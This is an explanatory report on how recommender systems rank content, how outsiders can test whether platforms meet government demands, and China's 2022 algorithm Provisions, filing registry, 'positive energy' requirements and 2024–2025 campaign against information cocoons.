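# What governments ask of recommender systems and how compliance can be tested

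## How recommender systems rank and what a test can measure

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, such as posts on Facebook, videos on TikTok and YouTube, or articles in a news app. Amazon introduced the first widely known one in the late 1990s to sell products. Social media companies followed only in the 2010s, according to Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). Before 2016, Twitter (now X) had a chronological feed, which showed posts from followed accounts, newest first. TikTok users, by contrast, spend almost all their time on a page that the recommender fills, and whom they follow has much less effect on what they see.

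Governments now want recommender systems to serve public goals, but their goals differ. Chinese regulators ask for "positive energy", an official term for uplifting content that fits the values the party-state promotes. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risk, meaning serious harm to society or to users. In the United States, the dispute has been over who controls TikTok's algorithm. Reformers in Western countries argue for long-term user value, the benefit users would endorse on reflection rather than what they click on in the moment. A platform can formally meet some of these demands without changing what any user sees. Following a post through the ranking process helps show how this can happen and how an outsider could detect it.

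### From candidate posts to a score

X offers the best view of that process, because the company published much of its code in March 2023 and again in January 2026, and released a set of ranking weights in August 2026. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes the 2023 version. Each time a user opens the feed, the software gathers about 1,500 candidate posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user follows. A simple model narrows this pool. A large neural network then uses several thousand facts about the user, the author, the post and past engagement to estimate how likely the user is to respond to each remaining post in various ways, such as replying, reposting, liking, opening the author's profile, watching the video or reacting negatively. The 2026 code has the same overall design but uses a newer prediction model. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code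 drops* lists 15 predicted actions in that code, including muting or blocking the author and reporting the post.

A platform first narrows the pool of posts because it cannot run its best model on every post while the user waits. It also cannot compare every possible feed, since a hundred posts can be ordered in more than 10¹⁵⁶ ways, according to testimony from MIT (2021). In practice, it scores posts one at a time and sorts them.

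The software predicts how users will react to posts mostly from past behavior. It looks for similar users and similar posts, and it treats two users as similar chiefly because they have engaged with similar things. The predictions are poor for any one person. Narayanan reports that users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1 percent of the posts recommended to them, and with only a little over 5 percent on TikTok. Across millions of users, though, the same predictions identify quite reliably which posts will draw a reaction.

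The last step turns the predictions into a single number:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here each p is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is the weight the platform gives to that action. This weighted sum is the ranking objective, the quantity that the recommender is built to maximize. Engineers can check the predictions against what users later do. No data can show that a weight is correct, because it is a judgment about how much an action such as a reply or a like ought to count, which Li and Gao stress is the platform's own choice. In 2023 X gave a reply 13.5 points, a repost 1 and a like 0.5, so a given probability of a reply counted 27 times as much as the same probability of a like. For August 2026, *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) gives about 20 points for copying a post's link, 5 for a reply, a quote or a share by direct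 message, 4 for a follow, and still 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. Other platforms count other things. YouTube ranked videos by the chance of a click until 2012, which led to a flood of misleading thumbnails, and then switched to expected watch time.

All of these are engagement signals, meaning behavior the platform uses for ranking. Engagement helps a platform decide whether to show a particular post to a particular person now, because every post brings immediate feedback. The company's larger aims, such as revenue, returning users and perhaps some civic ones, give no such guidance. Engagement is a proxy for those aims, but not a neutral one. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* that ranking by clicks, shares and likes favors short-term, individual values such as enjoyment and novelty over others such as caring for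 other people. A platform can also add non-engagement signals to the sum, such as survey answers or quality ratings.

A small example with made-up numbers shows how much a ranking depends on the weights. Suppose two posts compete for the top of one user's feed. For each post, the software predicts how likely the user is to like it, to comment on it, and to answer "yes" if a survey asked whether it was worth their time. A like has a weight of 1 and a comment has a weight of 15.

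| | Like | Comment | "Worth my time" | Score with survey weight 0 | Score with survey weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| Post B | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 1.47 |

With no weight on the survey, post A ranks well above B, and predicted comments account for 0.90 of its score of 1.00. A survey weight of 2 puts B first, even though the posts, the user and the forecasts are the same. B overtakes A only when the weight exceeds 1.825, which complicates compliance checks. A company that raised the weight from 0 to 1.8 could truthfully announce that its ranking now took account of users' considered opinions, but this user would still see A first, by 1.36 to 1.35.

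### Filters, boosts and retraining

The feed depends on more than each post's score. Software removes some posts that break the platform's rules, raises or lowers others, and spaces out posts by the same author. *Recommended Selves* (2026) gives the example of a user whose highest-scoring posts all come from one creator. The platform may reorder the feed for variety, usually because that keeps people engaged for longer.

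Such adjustments can have a larger effect than their size suggests. Narayanan simulated a viral post and lowered the chance that users would notice it in their feeds. A 10 percent reduction barely changed how many people the post reached. A 20 percent reduction cut its reach tenfold, because people who miss a post also don't share it. The exact figures depend on the simplified model, but the broader lesson for regulators is that a modest demotion rule applied after scoring may affect a post more than any weight in the scoring formula.

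Then the user reacts, and the reactions become training data for the next round of predictions. STRIPED's *Judicial Primer on Algorithmic Harms* (2026), from a public health program at Harvard, calls engagement-based algorithms "adaptive prediction loops" for this reason. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) describes the loop mathematically. In its model, the software keeps a tally of what each user has received and liked, combines it with watch time and general popularity, and draws the next recommendation from the result. People look more closely at the top of a feed than at the bottom, so part of what the system treats as preference is always a result of its own earlier ordering.

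Creators respond as well. If comments earn reach, some creators will write posts that provoke comments, which changes the pool of candidates for everybody. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, object that most recommenders in practical use ignore these effects and optimize each recommendation to each user in isolation. In a test, the immediate effect of a new weight may therefore differ from its effect after the models have retrained and creators have adjusted.

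### Four levels at which to set a goal

A public goal can enter this process at four levels, and success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. The stated goal is what the feed should do according to a law, a regulator or a company. The ranking objective is the weighted sum and the rules that modify it. Exposure is what users see and in what order. An outcome is what happens to users or society as a result, such as a change in mood, attitudes or sleep.

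Facebook found a gap between its stated goal and what users saw. In 2018 the company said it wanted people's feeds to show fewer posts from media and brands and more from friends and family. It changed its ranking objective to reflect this, using a measure called "meaningful social interactions" that added up the predicted likes, comments and other interactions and adjusted the total for how close the user was to the poster. But by 2019, according to Narayanan's reading of internal documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked, posts that provoked outrage and division were gaining reach because they also produce many interactions.

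Changing the weights can also leave exposure largely unchanged. Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 ranking process and ran it in a simulation calibrated on some 40 million posts about the 2024 US election. They wanted to narrow the gap in reach between posts linking to low-credibility sites and posts linking to mainstream news. Changing the weights had little effect or widened the gap. They did narrow it with a rule that held back a post's score until the post seemed likely to draw enough replies and quotes. This worked because low-credibility posts get a smaller share of their engagement from replies (33 percent, against 46 percent for high-credibility posts with the same total engagement), and in a plain sum, enough predicted likes can always make up for missing replies. The simulation did not include retraining or creators who adapt, so it shows only what could happen on X.

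Weights can greatly change a feed when they reward something very different from what the platform rewards. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues reordered people's own X feeds by values those people had chosen, such as caring or independent thought. Across 188 feeds, the rank correlation between the new order and X's was 0.06, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. In blinded comparisons, participants could tell which feed was which, though less well when they had adjusted several values at once.

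The step from exposure to outcome is the hardest. In a Facebook experiment published in 2023 and cited by Li and Gao, Nyhan and colleagues reduced how much users saw from like-minded sources, but users' attitudes did not measurably change. The intervention would have satisfied a law requiring less like-minded content, but not one requiring citizens to become less polarized.

### What governments can demand

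Some governments demand that platforms show more or less of certain content. China's call for "positive energy" is one example, and an order to demote misinformation would be another. These demands concern what users see, so an inspector can check compliance by counting what appears in feeds, provided that everyone agrees on what counts as positive or false. Reaching that agreement is most of the difficulty. The R Street Institute's *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms* (2025) warns that too much regulation of curation invites government control over the flow of information. This objection applies most strongly to demands about content.

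Other demands concern design. A government may tell a platform to offer a chronological feed, stop using certain data or add a user control. It is easy to verify that the control exists, but the rule does not address whether people use it or whether it helps those who do. In the United States, the distinction between content and design also matters legally. STRIPED urges courts to separate what users post from how the platform builds its product, because the reach of the First Amendment and of Section 230, which shields platforms from liability for users' posts, depends on that distinction. The American dispute over TikTok is the hardest to fit into any such classification, because a change of control determines who may set the ranking weights but not what they should be.

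The most ambitious demands specify an outcome, such as less harm to minors or a lower risk to elections, and let the company choose how to achieve it. Much of the European duty to reduce systemic risk works this way. These demands target what people care about, but compliance with them is the hardest to prove because school, family, news events and other apps also affect the same users.

### Methods of testing

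Document review means reading code, published weights, internal memos and risk assessments. It is the most direct way to learn the stated goal and the ranking objective, but it cannot show what reached users or how the feed affected them. What it reveals also depends on which documents are available. In *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, Edelson (2025) describes how she and her co-authors characterized five platforms' feeds from patents, academic papers, leaked design documents and company blogs. X's first release lacked key parameters, model weights and the data, according to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. The August 2026 release includes more, and outsiders can run parts of it themselves, according to Pensler's *Auf GitHub*.

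Even a full set of weights becomes outdated. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's reading of each successive release, reports that the penalty for a predicted "not interested" rose from 43.2 points in August 2026 to 55.72 in early December, with three values in between. The December release also contains a rule that removes reply points from posts that fish for replies. The final setting that turns this rule on is not in the public code, so a reader cannot tell whether the rule is active.

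In an A/B test, the platform randomly assigns users to different versions of its service and compares the groups. Because assignment is random, differences in what users see, what they do or how they answer a survey can be attributed to the version they were given. This is the strongest evidence of cause that a company can produce. Outsiders cannot run such a test on the platform's own ranking code without the company's help. The test also cannot show what creators would do if everyone had the new version, because both groups draw on the same pool of posts.

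In a holdout, a company keeps a random group of users on an old version for months while the rest get the updates. This can reveal slow effects that a two-week test would miss, such as users gradually tiring of the app or learning new habits from a change. But if the company makes twenty changes in the meantime, the comparison measures only their combined effect.

Researchers without internal access to a company can run a sock-puppet audit, in which scripted accounts follow, scroll and watch according to a plan and record what the recommender shows them. The auditor controls how the accounts differ, so the method is good at showing how recommendations change with age, location or viewing history. But it cannot measure effects on people's mood, attitudes or sleep, and the scripted behavior may not resemble any real person's.

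In a browser-extension experiment, consenting users install software that reorders their feeds without the platform's cooperation. Unlike a test with scripted accounts, the experiment can measure how a change in exposure affects real people. The extension can rearrange, hide or add to what the platform delivers to the browser, but it cannot change which candidates the platform selects for ranking or retrain the platform's models. It also usually misses what participants see in the platform's phone app.

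## China's positive energy rules and algorithm registry

China was the first country to put recommender systems under detailed, binding rules. Four agencies led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, signed the rules on December 31, 2021, and they took effect on March 1, 2022. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022) is a full English translation, made at Stanford University. Article 2 defines algorithmic recommendation broadly enough to include not only feeds but also search filters, software that generates content, and systems that assign orders to delivery drivers.

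### The quarrel with Toutiao

According to *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024), the rules grew out of a conflict between the Communist Party and Toutiao, a news app that ByteDance launched in 2012, before it created TikTok. By 2016 Toutiao was China's most popular news app. In December of that year ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the magazine *Caijing* that the software simply matched people with content that interested them. He said the company did not want to teach anyone values and did not need an editor-in-chief. The same month the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, ran an editorial arguing that the age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief more than ever. Three more critical articles followed in September 2017. One criticized "information cocoons", narrow streams of personalized content that regulators later targeted in a separate campaign.

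Regulators acted against apps well before they had a rule on ranking. In December 2017 the CAC's Beijing branch summoned Toutiao's managers over vulgar content and a missing permit. Two days later the app dropped its "Society" channel and made "New Era" a default channel. The new channel was named after a Xi-era political slogan and carried news that followed the Party's line. The new default changed what users were shown at once, whether or not the ranking weights also changed. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and the broadcasting regulator permanently banned another ByteDance app, used for sharing jokes.

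Sheehan also explains why the Party cared so much. Since 1949, it had largely decided which stories the media featured. Even after private outlets and websites appeared, officials could hold a person responsible for putting a story at the top. Toutiao handed that decision to software that chose stories based on each reader's interests.

The wording of the 2022 rules is similar to that of the 2019 content rules. A draft of the 2019 rules, described in the South China Morning Post's *China’s internet regulator orders online AI algorithms to promote ‘mainstream values’*, required platforms to steer users toward approved material, such as items on Xi Jinping Thought or the country's economic and social development. It barred them from recommending sexually suggestive content, extravagant lifestyles or celebrity scandals.

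In September 2021, nine agencies, including the Party's propaganda department, published a three-year plan that made positive energy "the general requirement" for governing algorithms. DigiChina translated the plan as *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening Overall Governance of Internet Information Service Algorithms* (2021).

### What the Provisions require of ranking

The Provisions cover nearly every step a platform takes to turn a pool of posts into a feed. The table lists the articles that matter most for ranking, and its last column shows whether the Provisions themselves set a fine for breaching each one.

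| Article | Duty of the provider | Step or level it reaches | Own fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Uphold mainstream values and spread positive energy | Stated goal | No |
| 8 | Review models, data and results regularly; build no model that leads users to addiction or excessive consumption | Ranking objective | Yes |
| 10 | Keep keywords for unlawful or harmful content out of users' interest profiles | Predictions | Yes |
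| 11 | Favor mainstream-value content in prominent places | Exposure | No |
| 13 | In news services, carry news only from outlets within a scope set by the state | Pool of candidates | No |
| 14 | Do not over-recommend content or manipulate hot lists and search rankings | Exposure | Yes |
| 17 | Offer a way out of personalization, and let users choose or delete their tags | User control | Yes |
| 24 and 26 | File the algorithm and display the filing number | Documents | Yes |

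Article 6 sets a goal but gives no method for reaching it. Article 11 names the places where favored content must appear: front pages and main screens, hot-search terms, selected topics, topic lists and pop-up windows. An inspector can check these by opening the app. The article also requires a mechanism for manual intervention, so staff must be able to override the software. A platform could therefore comply by reserving the top few slots of its front page for approved items and leaving the ranking below them unchanged.

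Article 8 comes closest to regulating the ranking objective. It bans models that lead users to addiction, and a recommender that maximizes expected watch time is an obvious candidate for a violation. But the article sets no threshold, and a company could argue that people watch for hours because they enjoy the videos. Still, the company can't easily avoid the article's requirement to examine its models and their results regularly.

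Article 12 encourages platforms to cut repetition and spread similar items apart. It does not concern the weights in a scoring formula, although the English version uses the phrase "content de-weighting". The Chinese term is 去重, which in computing ordinarily means removing duplicates.

Articles 11 and 14 are hard to reconcile. Article 11 requires a platform to intervene in its hot-search list to favor certain content, while Article 14 prohibits it from using algorithms to control hot-search terms. A platform can obey both only if it knows which interventions officials will regard as guidance and which as manipulation, and the text does not explain how to tell them apart.

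Article 17 gives users a choice that few other countries guaranteed in 2022. Providers must offer either a version that does not target individual characteristics or a convenient way to switch algorithmic recommendation off. CSIS's *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, a translated Chinese commentary, calls the Provisions a world first and discusses how hard they would be to implement. One difficulty is that the article does not specify what users see instead. A chronological feed, a list of the most popular items and a page chosen by editors would all seem to qualify, but they would expose users to very different content. Experiments on such switches, described later, show that the replacement matters a good deal.

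For the articles marked "yes", officials first issue a warning and order the provider to correct the problem. If the provider refuses or the circumstances are serious, they can suspend updates to the service and impose a small fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (at most about US$14,000). For Articles 6 and 11, the Provisions refer officials to other applicable laws and rules, so the duty to spread positive energy has no penalty of its own. Toutiao's three-week removal from the app stores suggests that regulators had little need for one.

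### The registry as a procedure

The Provisions also created the algorithm registry. Article 24 requires providers of any recommendation service with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities" to file with the registry, but it defines neither phrase.

Within 10 working days of starting the service, a provider must file its name, the form of the service, the field of use, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to publish. Within 30 working days, the regulator must either accept a complete filing, issue a number and publish the entry, or refuse an incomplete filing and explain why. The provider displays the number in its app or on its website with a link to the public entry. It must report any change to the filed information within 10 working days and cancel the filing within 20 working days of closing the service. A provider that files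 false material can lose its filing and be fined.

On paper, filing only notifies the regulator, since the service may already be running when the provider files and incomplete papers are the only stated ground for refusal. Practice may differ. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* describes two scholars' disagreement over the related procedure for generative AI. Angela Huyue Zhang reports that, according to lawyers, many firms now only register their security assessments, while Matt Sheehan finds that regulators began to treat registration more like licensing. Liu Tianlong's (刘田龙, 2025) *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* finds that the legal nature of recommender filings is in dispute, that their required content has no clear limits, and that the system lacks a proper mechanism for making information public.

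The first evidence of what companies file came in August 2022, when the CAC published 30 entries, including algorithms from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China’s Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, read them for the Carnegie Endowment, together with the user manual for companies. Most public entries were a single page with six short answers under headings such as "Algorithm Operating Mechanism". The entry for the hot-search list of Weibo, a microblogging platform, amounts to this formula:

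heat = (search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate coefficient

As Sheehan and Du remark, someone who had never seen the algorithm could have guessed this much. The formula does not show how or over what period Weibo measures each kind of popularity, or how it sets the coefficient. It also has no term for mainstream values, although Article 11 requires platforms to favor them in several places, including hot-search lists. If Weibo does favor them, it must do so outside the published formula, perhaps through the staff who can intervene by hand.

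Companies give the regulator more information than the public can see. Sheehan and Du found from screenshots in the manual that companies must name every open-source and self-built data set used to train the model, give its source, and state whether the inputs include biometric or other personal information. Companies also upload the self-assessment as a PDF that the public cannot open. Other parts of the form have titles such as "Algorithm Strategy" and "Algorithm Risk and Prevention Mechanism", but the manual does not show those pages. Companies do not appear to hand over their code, contrary to some early reports.

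It is therefore only partly known whether the filings state a ranking objective. The public entries can describe one in general terms, as Weibo's does. Neither the items listed in Article 24 nor the disclosures that Sheehan and Du could identify include weights, though a company might describe them under "Algorithm Strategy". A company that doesn't could raise the weight on comments tenfold without having to update its filing, because the duty to update covers only information already filed. The 2021 plan went further by calling on officials to urge companies to disclose their "optimization objectives". In the binding text, Article 16 requires providers to publicize basic principles, purposes and main operating mechanisms, which a company can do in a paragraph.

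Officials are more likely to learn the weights through inspection. Article 28 requires providers to keep network records and give inspectors technical and data support. But officials may struggle to interpret the material. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which ByteDance employees had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their system to CAC officials. That was in the registry's first year, and officials may have learned a great deal since.

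The number of recommenders now in the registry is hard to determine. The 30 entries of August 2022 were only the first batch. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* distinguishes between records for recommendation-type algorithms, for "deep synthesis" (software that generates or alters media) and for generative AI services. The generative AI list had reached 796 services by the end of February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), but that total does not show how many recommenders companies have filed.

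### Could positive energy be measured?

The 2022 Provisions and the 2021 plan both use "positive energy" without defining it, even though the plan calls for raising the "accuracy and efficacy" of its dissemination. To optimize for positive energy, a platform's engineers need a number for each post, or at least a label.

The Internet Society of China's *Management Specification for Recommendation Algorithms of Internet Platform Enterprises* (2025), a voluntary industry standard, goes furthest toward supplying one. A government-linked research academy drafted it with several companies, including Alibaba and the video platform Kuaishou, and it took effect on December 24, 2025. It interprets mainstream values as a duty to identify high-quality, compliant content and recommend it more strongly, while limiting vulgar, poor or illegal content. Companies should also assess whether the output of their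 algorithms is "healthy" and "positive". The standard suggests three numerical indicators for recommenders: how much of the available content the system covers, how well recommendations match users' interests, and how satisfied users are. None of them measures positive energy, and the second could reward the kind of matching that Zhang Yiming defended in 2016.

A regulator who wanted a number could start with a share of exposure:

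positive energy share = views of posts labeled positive ÷ views of all posts

The division is easy, but the result depends on how posts are labeled positive. Labeling by source could count every post from a state account. Labeling by subject would use an official list of encouraged themes. Labeling by tone would count any post that viewers find uplifting, regardless of who made it.

These measures can move in opposite directions. In an invented feed with 100 views, state accounts receive 30, 20 for cheerful items and 10 for grim reports of accidents. Private accounts receive the other 70, including 20 for uplifting clips, such as neighbors helping each other after a storm. The positive energy share is 30 percent measured by source and 40 percent measured by tone. If the platform replaces 10 views of the uplifting private clips with 10 views of grim state reports, the share rises to 40 percent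 by source but falls to 30 percent by tone, so the platform could report the same change as progress or decline.

All of these measure exposure. If the aim is for citizens to feel more hopeful or trust the government more, the regulator also needs to measure outcomes, for example by repeatedly surveying people who received different feeds. The standard recommends surveying samples of users about unfair treatment and intrusive notifications once an algorithm is running. It also recommends trying new algorithms on a limited group or in a controlled experiment before full release. A company that follows this advice could use the same methods to test for an effect on mood or attitudes, but it would need to be told which effect to look for.

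The lack of a definition may suit the authorities. If they published a metric, companies could optimize for it and claim to have complied, whatever their front pages showed on a politically sensitive day. Without one, officials can judge each case as it arises. The Party had a similar arrangement with human editors, who worked without a formula and knew they would answer for mistakes.

### The official case and its critics

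Officials defend the rules as a response to abuses. The 2021 plan states that unreasonable uses of algorithms disturb markets, society and the spread of information, and threaten "ideological security", fairness and users' rights. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Standardized Algorithm Recommendations*, which explains the legal principles behind the rules, starts from the premise that algorithms are now everywhere in production and daily life, and that people depend on them to find useful information.

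Sheehan documents some of the abuses, including deceptive medical advertising on Toutiao and persistent near-pornographic content on news apps. An employee of one news app told Sheehan that whenever monthly users began to fall, the team put more sexual content into people's feeds and the numbers recovered. Pursuing engagement in this way clearly went against users' interests, and a rule against addictive models is a reasonable response.

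The Provisions also contain protections that go beyond the Party's worries about content. After a 2020 magazine article described how delivery algorithms endangered drivers, public anger led to a provision on workers' pay and rest. Other provisions protect older users from fraud and bar unreasonable price discrimination. Sheehan concludes that academics, journalists, companies and the public all shaped the text, even though the original motive was to control content. But the final version of Article 10 dropped the earlier draft's ban on discriminatory or biased user tags, according to DigiChina's comparison of the two.

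Critics object first that the central terms are vague, and the text indeed does not define "positive energy", "mainstream value orientations" or "social mobilization capabilities". A vague duty is most burdensome where the regulator has broad powers, because a cautious company will remove or demote more than any rule requires. Foreigners are not the only critics, as Liu also complains that the limits of filing are unclear.

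The other objection is that the rules extend state control over what people read. Sheehan and Du compare the registry with model cards, short public documents in which AI developers report how a model performs, often for different groups of people. Chinese citizens see only a version of each filing with little detail and are not invited to judge bias, so the government alone decides what counts as a risk. They argue that the registry reinforces the Party's role as final arbiter.

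Party theorists would largely agree that the rules are meant to give the state power over public discourse. In *用主流价值导向驾驭算法的内在动因、本质透视与实践路径*, Wan Xinrong (万欣荣), who teaches Marxism at Sun Yat-sen University, quotes Xi's call to steer algorithms with mainstream values in order to improve the guidance of public opinion. Wan then analyzes the policy as a matter of the power to lead, to manage and to set the terms of public discourse. The dispute is over whether the state ought to have this power.

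### What users are shown

If the rules work as intended, approved content should be prominent on Chinese platforms. Lu, Liu and Zhou (2026) looked for it on Bilibili, a large video platform. They recorded the 100 trending videos every hour for 91 days, along with the videos the site recommended beside them. More than 80 percent of the videos recommended beside trending videos from state accounts also came from state accounts.

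A user who opens a trending state video will therefore find mostly other state videos alongside it. This is good evidence of what users are shown, but much weaker evidence that Bilibili promotes state videos on purpose, because a recommender with no political instructions could produce the same pattern. Suppose a video about an aircraft carrier launch is trending. Its viewers tend to watch other navy videos, most of which come from state broadcasters and military accounts, so software that matches videos by subject and shared audience will fill the list with state videos.

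Simple arithmetic shows how completely the two explanations can overlap. Express the mix of videos as odds, the number of state videos for each private one, and let the boost be the factor by which the platform favors state videos:

odds in recommendations = odds in the available supply × boost

When state accounts made 80 percent of the recommended videos on a subject, the odds are 4 to 1. If they also made 80 percent of the available videos, the supply odds are the same and the boost is 1, meaning no boost. If they made two thirds of the available videos, the supply odds are 2 to 1, and the platform must have doubled a state video's chances relative to a private one's. The recommended list looks the same in both cases, so researchers need to know the supply to tell them apart. Ideally, they would also compare pairs of videos on the same subject, of the same age and with similar early engagement,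 one from a state account and one from a private account.

The supply of state videos can be large. In *Decentralized Propaganda in the Era of Digital Media* (2025), Lu, Pan and colleagues collected more than five million videos from over 18,000 accounts tied to the regime on Douyin, ByteDance's short-video app for the Chinese market. They describe a decentralized system in which tens of thousands of government workers and insiders produce material, and content flows in many directions instead of only from the top down. With that much available, a recommender that optimized only for engagement would still serve a good deal of state content. Because the study covers a different platform, it can't provide the missing baseline for Bilibili, but it makes a supply-side explanation credible.

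Policy also affects supply. Article 13 restricts news services to reports from outlets within a scope set by the state, so private accounts have less to offer on many public events. A state that writes much of the material and limits who else may report the news can get high exposure without any change to ranking weights. The Bilibili figures therefore leave open whether Chinese platforms have changed their ranking objectives to serve the state. That question hardly matters for checking compliance with Article 11, which concerns what appears in prominent places.

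### The draft of July 2026

Xi led a Politburo study session on governing cyberspace in November 2025. Such sessions signal the Party leadership's priorities but do not themselves change platforms' obligations. According to Sheehan, Xi set the general direction for the earlier rules, while mid-level officials, scholars and companies worked out the provisions.

On July 3, 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China (国家互联网信息办公室, 2026) published a revised draft of the Measures for Internet Information Services, one of the general regulations that the 2022 Provisions are based on, and opened a second round of public comment. The draft would expand the Measures from 27 articles to 94. MLex's *China proposes unified internet rules covering AI, platforms, content services* (2026) describes the draft as a single framework for duties now spread across dozens of rules, including those on recommendation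 algorithms, generative AI and livestreaming.

Article 23 of the draft comes closer than the 2022 text to describing favored content. The state "encourages" material that promotes socialist core values and revolutionary, traditional and rule-of-law culture, shows the people's struggles and the nation's high spirits, displays highlights of economic development and the rule of law, or furthers national unity. A platform could turn this list into subject labels, but it would still have to decide, for example, whether a video about a village that waited ten years for a paved road shows a highlight of development or a failure of local government.

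Article 25 of the draft also bars providers from putting harmful information, such as sensational treatment of emergencies and major legal cases, where it readily catches users' attention. Outside inspectors could check compliance by looking at the page, as with the present Article 11, but the same argument over labels would apply.

A new section on "intelligent information services" covers recommenders directly. According to a summary by the business news outlet Yicai (第一财经, 2026), providers could not force people to use such services or use algorithms to disrupt online opinion or evade supervision. Yicai also lists new enforcement measures, including a ban on registering new users and an official list of seriously untrustworthy entities in the internet sector. These could matter more to a large platform than a fine of 100,000 yuan. Because the 2022 Provisions leave breaches of Articles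 6 and 11 to other laws and regulations, a stronger general regulation could give officials firmer grounds to penalize a platform that fails to promote mainstream values.

The comment period closed on August 2, 2026. The draft is not binding unless the government adopts it, and until then the 2022 Provisions continue to apply.

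## China's campaign against information cocoons

The 2022 Provisions barred models that lead users to addiction and encouraged platforms to cut repetition, but they set no test for either. In November 2024 the CAC and three other agencies began a campaign to make large platforms carry out these duties. For feeds, the campaign mainly targeted information cocoons, which the *People's Daily* had already criticized in 2017.

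### The notice and the checklist

The other three agencies were the industry ministry, the public security ministry, which runs the police, and the national market regulator, according to TechNode's *Chinese authorities issue notice to regulate online platform algorithms* (2024). Their notice, dated November 12 and announced on November 24, gave platforms until February 14, 2025. Besides cocoons, it covered manipulated trending lists, algorithms that harm delivery workers, and price discrimination against regular customers.

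Companies had to check themselves against a list issued under the notice and correct any problems. Cai Ming (蔡明) goes through the list for the law firm Guantao in *“清朗行动”视角下的算法合规路径与实务参考*. Several items concern interest tags, the labels such as "football" or "pets" that a platform attaches to users to choose posts for them. A platform may not force users to pick tags, and it must let them see and manage the ones it uses. The 2022 Provisions already allow users to switch off personalized recommendation. When they do, the platform must stop it at once, keep the app working normally and not show frequent pop-ups urging them to switch it back on. When someone marks a post "not interested", the platform should show similar posts less often.

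To increase diversity, platforms should remove duplicates and space out similar items. They also need a mechanism to prevent addiction. For both, the checklist asks companies to summarize their results and cooperate with inspectors. For trending lists, it requires logs of the time, each item's rank and the data behind its heat score. With those logs, officials could check a ranking far more closely than they can with the one-line formula in Weibo's registry entry.

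Most of these items can be measured, though Cai's account includes no numerical threshold for any of them. The tests below are possible ways to measure them and are not part of the checklist.

| Checklist item | Possible test | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| No forced choice of interest tags | Open a new account and try to skip the screen | User control |
| Users can manage their tags | Delete a tag and count posts on that subject before and after | User control and exposure |
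| Personalization can be switched off | Check whether accounts that follow the same people but have different viewing histories get the same feed | Exposure |
| "Not interested" reduces similar posts | Compare the share of similar posts before and after the click | Exposure |
| More diverse recommendations | Calculate the mix of topics in many users' feeds | Exposure |
| Prevention of addiction | Compare compulsive use in randomly assigned groups | Outcome |

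Diversity needs the most care. One simple measure is the chance that two videos drawn at random from a feed, with replacement, belong to different topics:

variety = 1 − (share₁² + share₂² + … + shareₙ²)

If a user's next 100 videos include 50 about football, 30 about cooking and 20 about travel, the variety score is 1 − (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04), or 0.62. If the platform plays them in three blocks, 97 of the 99 neighboring pairs share a topic. Alternating football with the other subjects reduces that number to zero, but the score stays at 0.62 because the user still gets the same 100 videos. A platform could therefore report a large drop in repetition after changing only the order. It could also raise the score to 0.82 without changing the feed, by relabeling the football videos as five separate leagues with 10 videos each.

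A large platform can do all of this. Before the campaign began, *Full-stage Diversified Recommendation* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reported large online experiments with more diverse recommendations on a short-video platform.

Addiction is harder to measure, because long hours of use don't prove it. A company would have to survey users, or look for signs such as repeated late-night sessions, and then compare groups that received different versions of the feed. But it can meet the checklist by describing its reminders and time limits, without showing that anyone uses the app less compulsively.

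### What the companies did

Douyin's vice president, Li Liang, responded on January 8, 2025, by rejecting the idea that the app's algorithms contribute to filter bubbles, TechNode reported. The same month, the company announced ten measures to increase transparency. On March 30, six weeks after the deadline, Douyin's president, Han Shangyou, launched a website explaining how the app recommends videos.

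The site describes two models. The "two-tower" model helps find candidate videos. One neural network turns information about the user into a list of numbers, another does the same for each video, and the closer the two lists are, the more likely the app is to recommend the video. A "Wide & Deep" model then scores the candidates. Its wide part memorizes which features have gone together in past data, and its deep part generalizes to rare or new combinations. Feng's *ByteDance-owned Douyin sheds light on recommendation algorithm amid regulatory pressure* reports that, according to the site, the software uses likes, follows, shares and watch time, and finds correlations between behavior and content features without understanding the content.

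This is more than the registry's public entries offered, but it describes a type of system that was already standard in the industry. An outsider would need the weights to judge whether Douyin favors variety. *今天,我们需要什么样的互联网算法* (Guangming Online 光明网, 2025) reports a little more detail from Han, who spoke at a forum in Nanning on the day of the launch. Han said that users soon tire of a single kind of content, so Douyin had made breaking cocoons an important goal and built a model with more than 100 objectives. It had also made more use of people's searches. The number of objectives reveals little by itself, because if watch time dominates the weighted sum, the others can hardly alter the order of the feed. Han's reasoning also suggests a limit to what the company will do voluntarily, since keeping people watching may take less variety than regulators want.

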